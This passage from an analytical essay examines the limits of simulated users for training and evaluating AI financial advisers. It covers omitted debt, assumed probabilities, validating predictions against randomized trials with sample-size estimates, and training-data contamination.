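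The model also leaves out borrowing, although "debt" was one of the most prominent words in people's requests. Suppose a saver owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying it off would save her $1,000 a year. Telling her to do so may be the best advice she could get, but it is worth nothing in the simulation. Choukhmane and colleagues used their model only to describe advice, but if a developer used it to supply a reward, training would teach the chatbot to stop mentioning debt.

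A second branch of a business is much harder to simulate than a pension. Suppose a successful branch would earn the owner $50,000 and a failed one would cost her $40,000. Expanding is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 44%. An adviser trained in the simulation will learn to recommend expansion if the developer sets that chance at 50%, and to warn against it if the developer sets it at 40%. Running more simulations would only estimate the developer's assumed chance more precisely, without showing whether it was correct.

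The developer could instead run the simulation with a range of plausible numbers and reward advice that does well across most of them. This would show which recommendations depend on a guess. It wouldn't reveal a factor that every version leaves out, as the life-cycle model leaves out debt.

### Checking a simulation against real outcomes

To test a simulation properly, the developer would record its predictions before a randomized trial of two advisers: how many people will follow each one, and how much better off they will be. After the trial, the developer would compare each prediction with the results. Both need checking separately because their errors can cancel out. A simulation that overstated compliance and understated the benefit of saving could still predict the right total benefit.

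Researchers don't need to wait until the participants are 60, because the life-cycle model also predicts how much people will save within a year and how they will spend after losing a job. If annual savings vary between people with a standard deviation of $10,000, a trial with about 40 people per group could distinguish the $9,000 effect of full compliance from the $2,700 effect of partial compliance. A trial to find out which of two good advisers is better would need far more people, about 6,300 per group if their effects differ by $500 a year.

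None of the studies described here compared a simulation's prediction with what later happened in the lives of people who received advice. Among the studies of training, Suh and colleagues came closest by checking simulated progress against real people's choices, but those choices were only preferences. Zhou and colleagues compared outcomes, but only whether the assistant completed a customer's request. Across tasks of different difficulty, the average gap between the success rates of simulated and real customers was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 between separate groups of people. Simulated customers can therefore predict fairly well whether an assistant will succeed at changing a flight, even when they don't talk like people, but this is little evidence of whether simulated savers would predict anyone's savings.

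Repeating a finished trial in simulation would be a cheaper first check. A developer could give simulated business owners the Kenyan entrepreneurs' starting circumstances, connect them to the same assistant and see whether strong businesses gain and weak ones lose. The simulated owners would have to choose badly among the assistant's suggestions for the same reasons as the real ones. The check would be fair only if the model simulating the owners had not been trained on accounts of the trial, which would be hard to guarantee because the trial is so well known.
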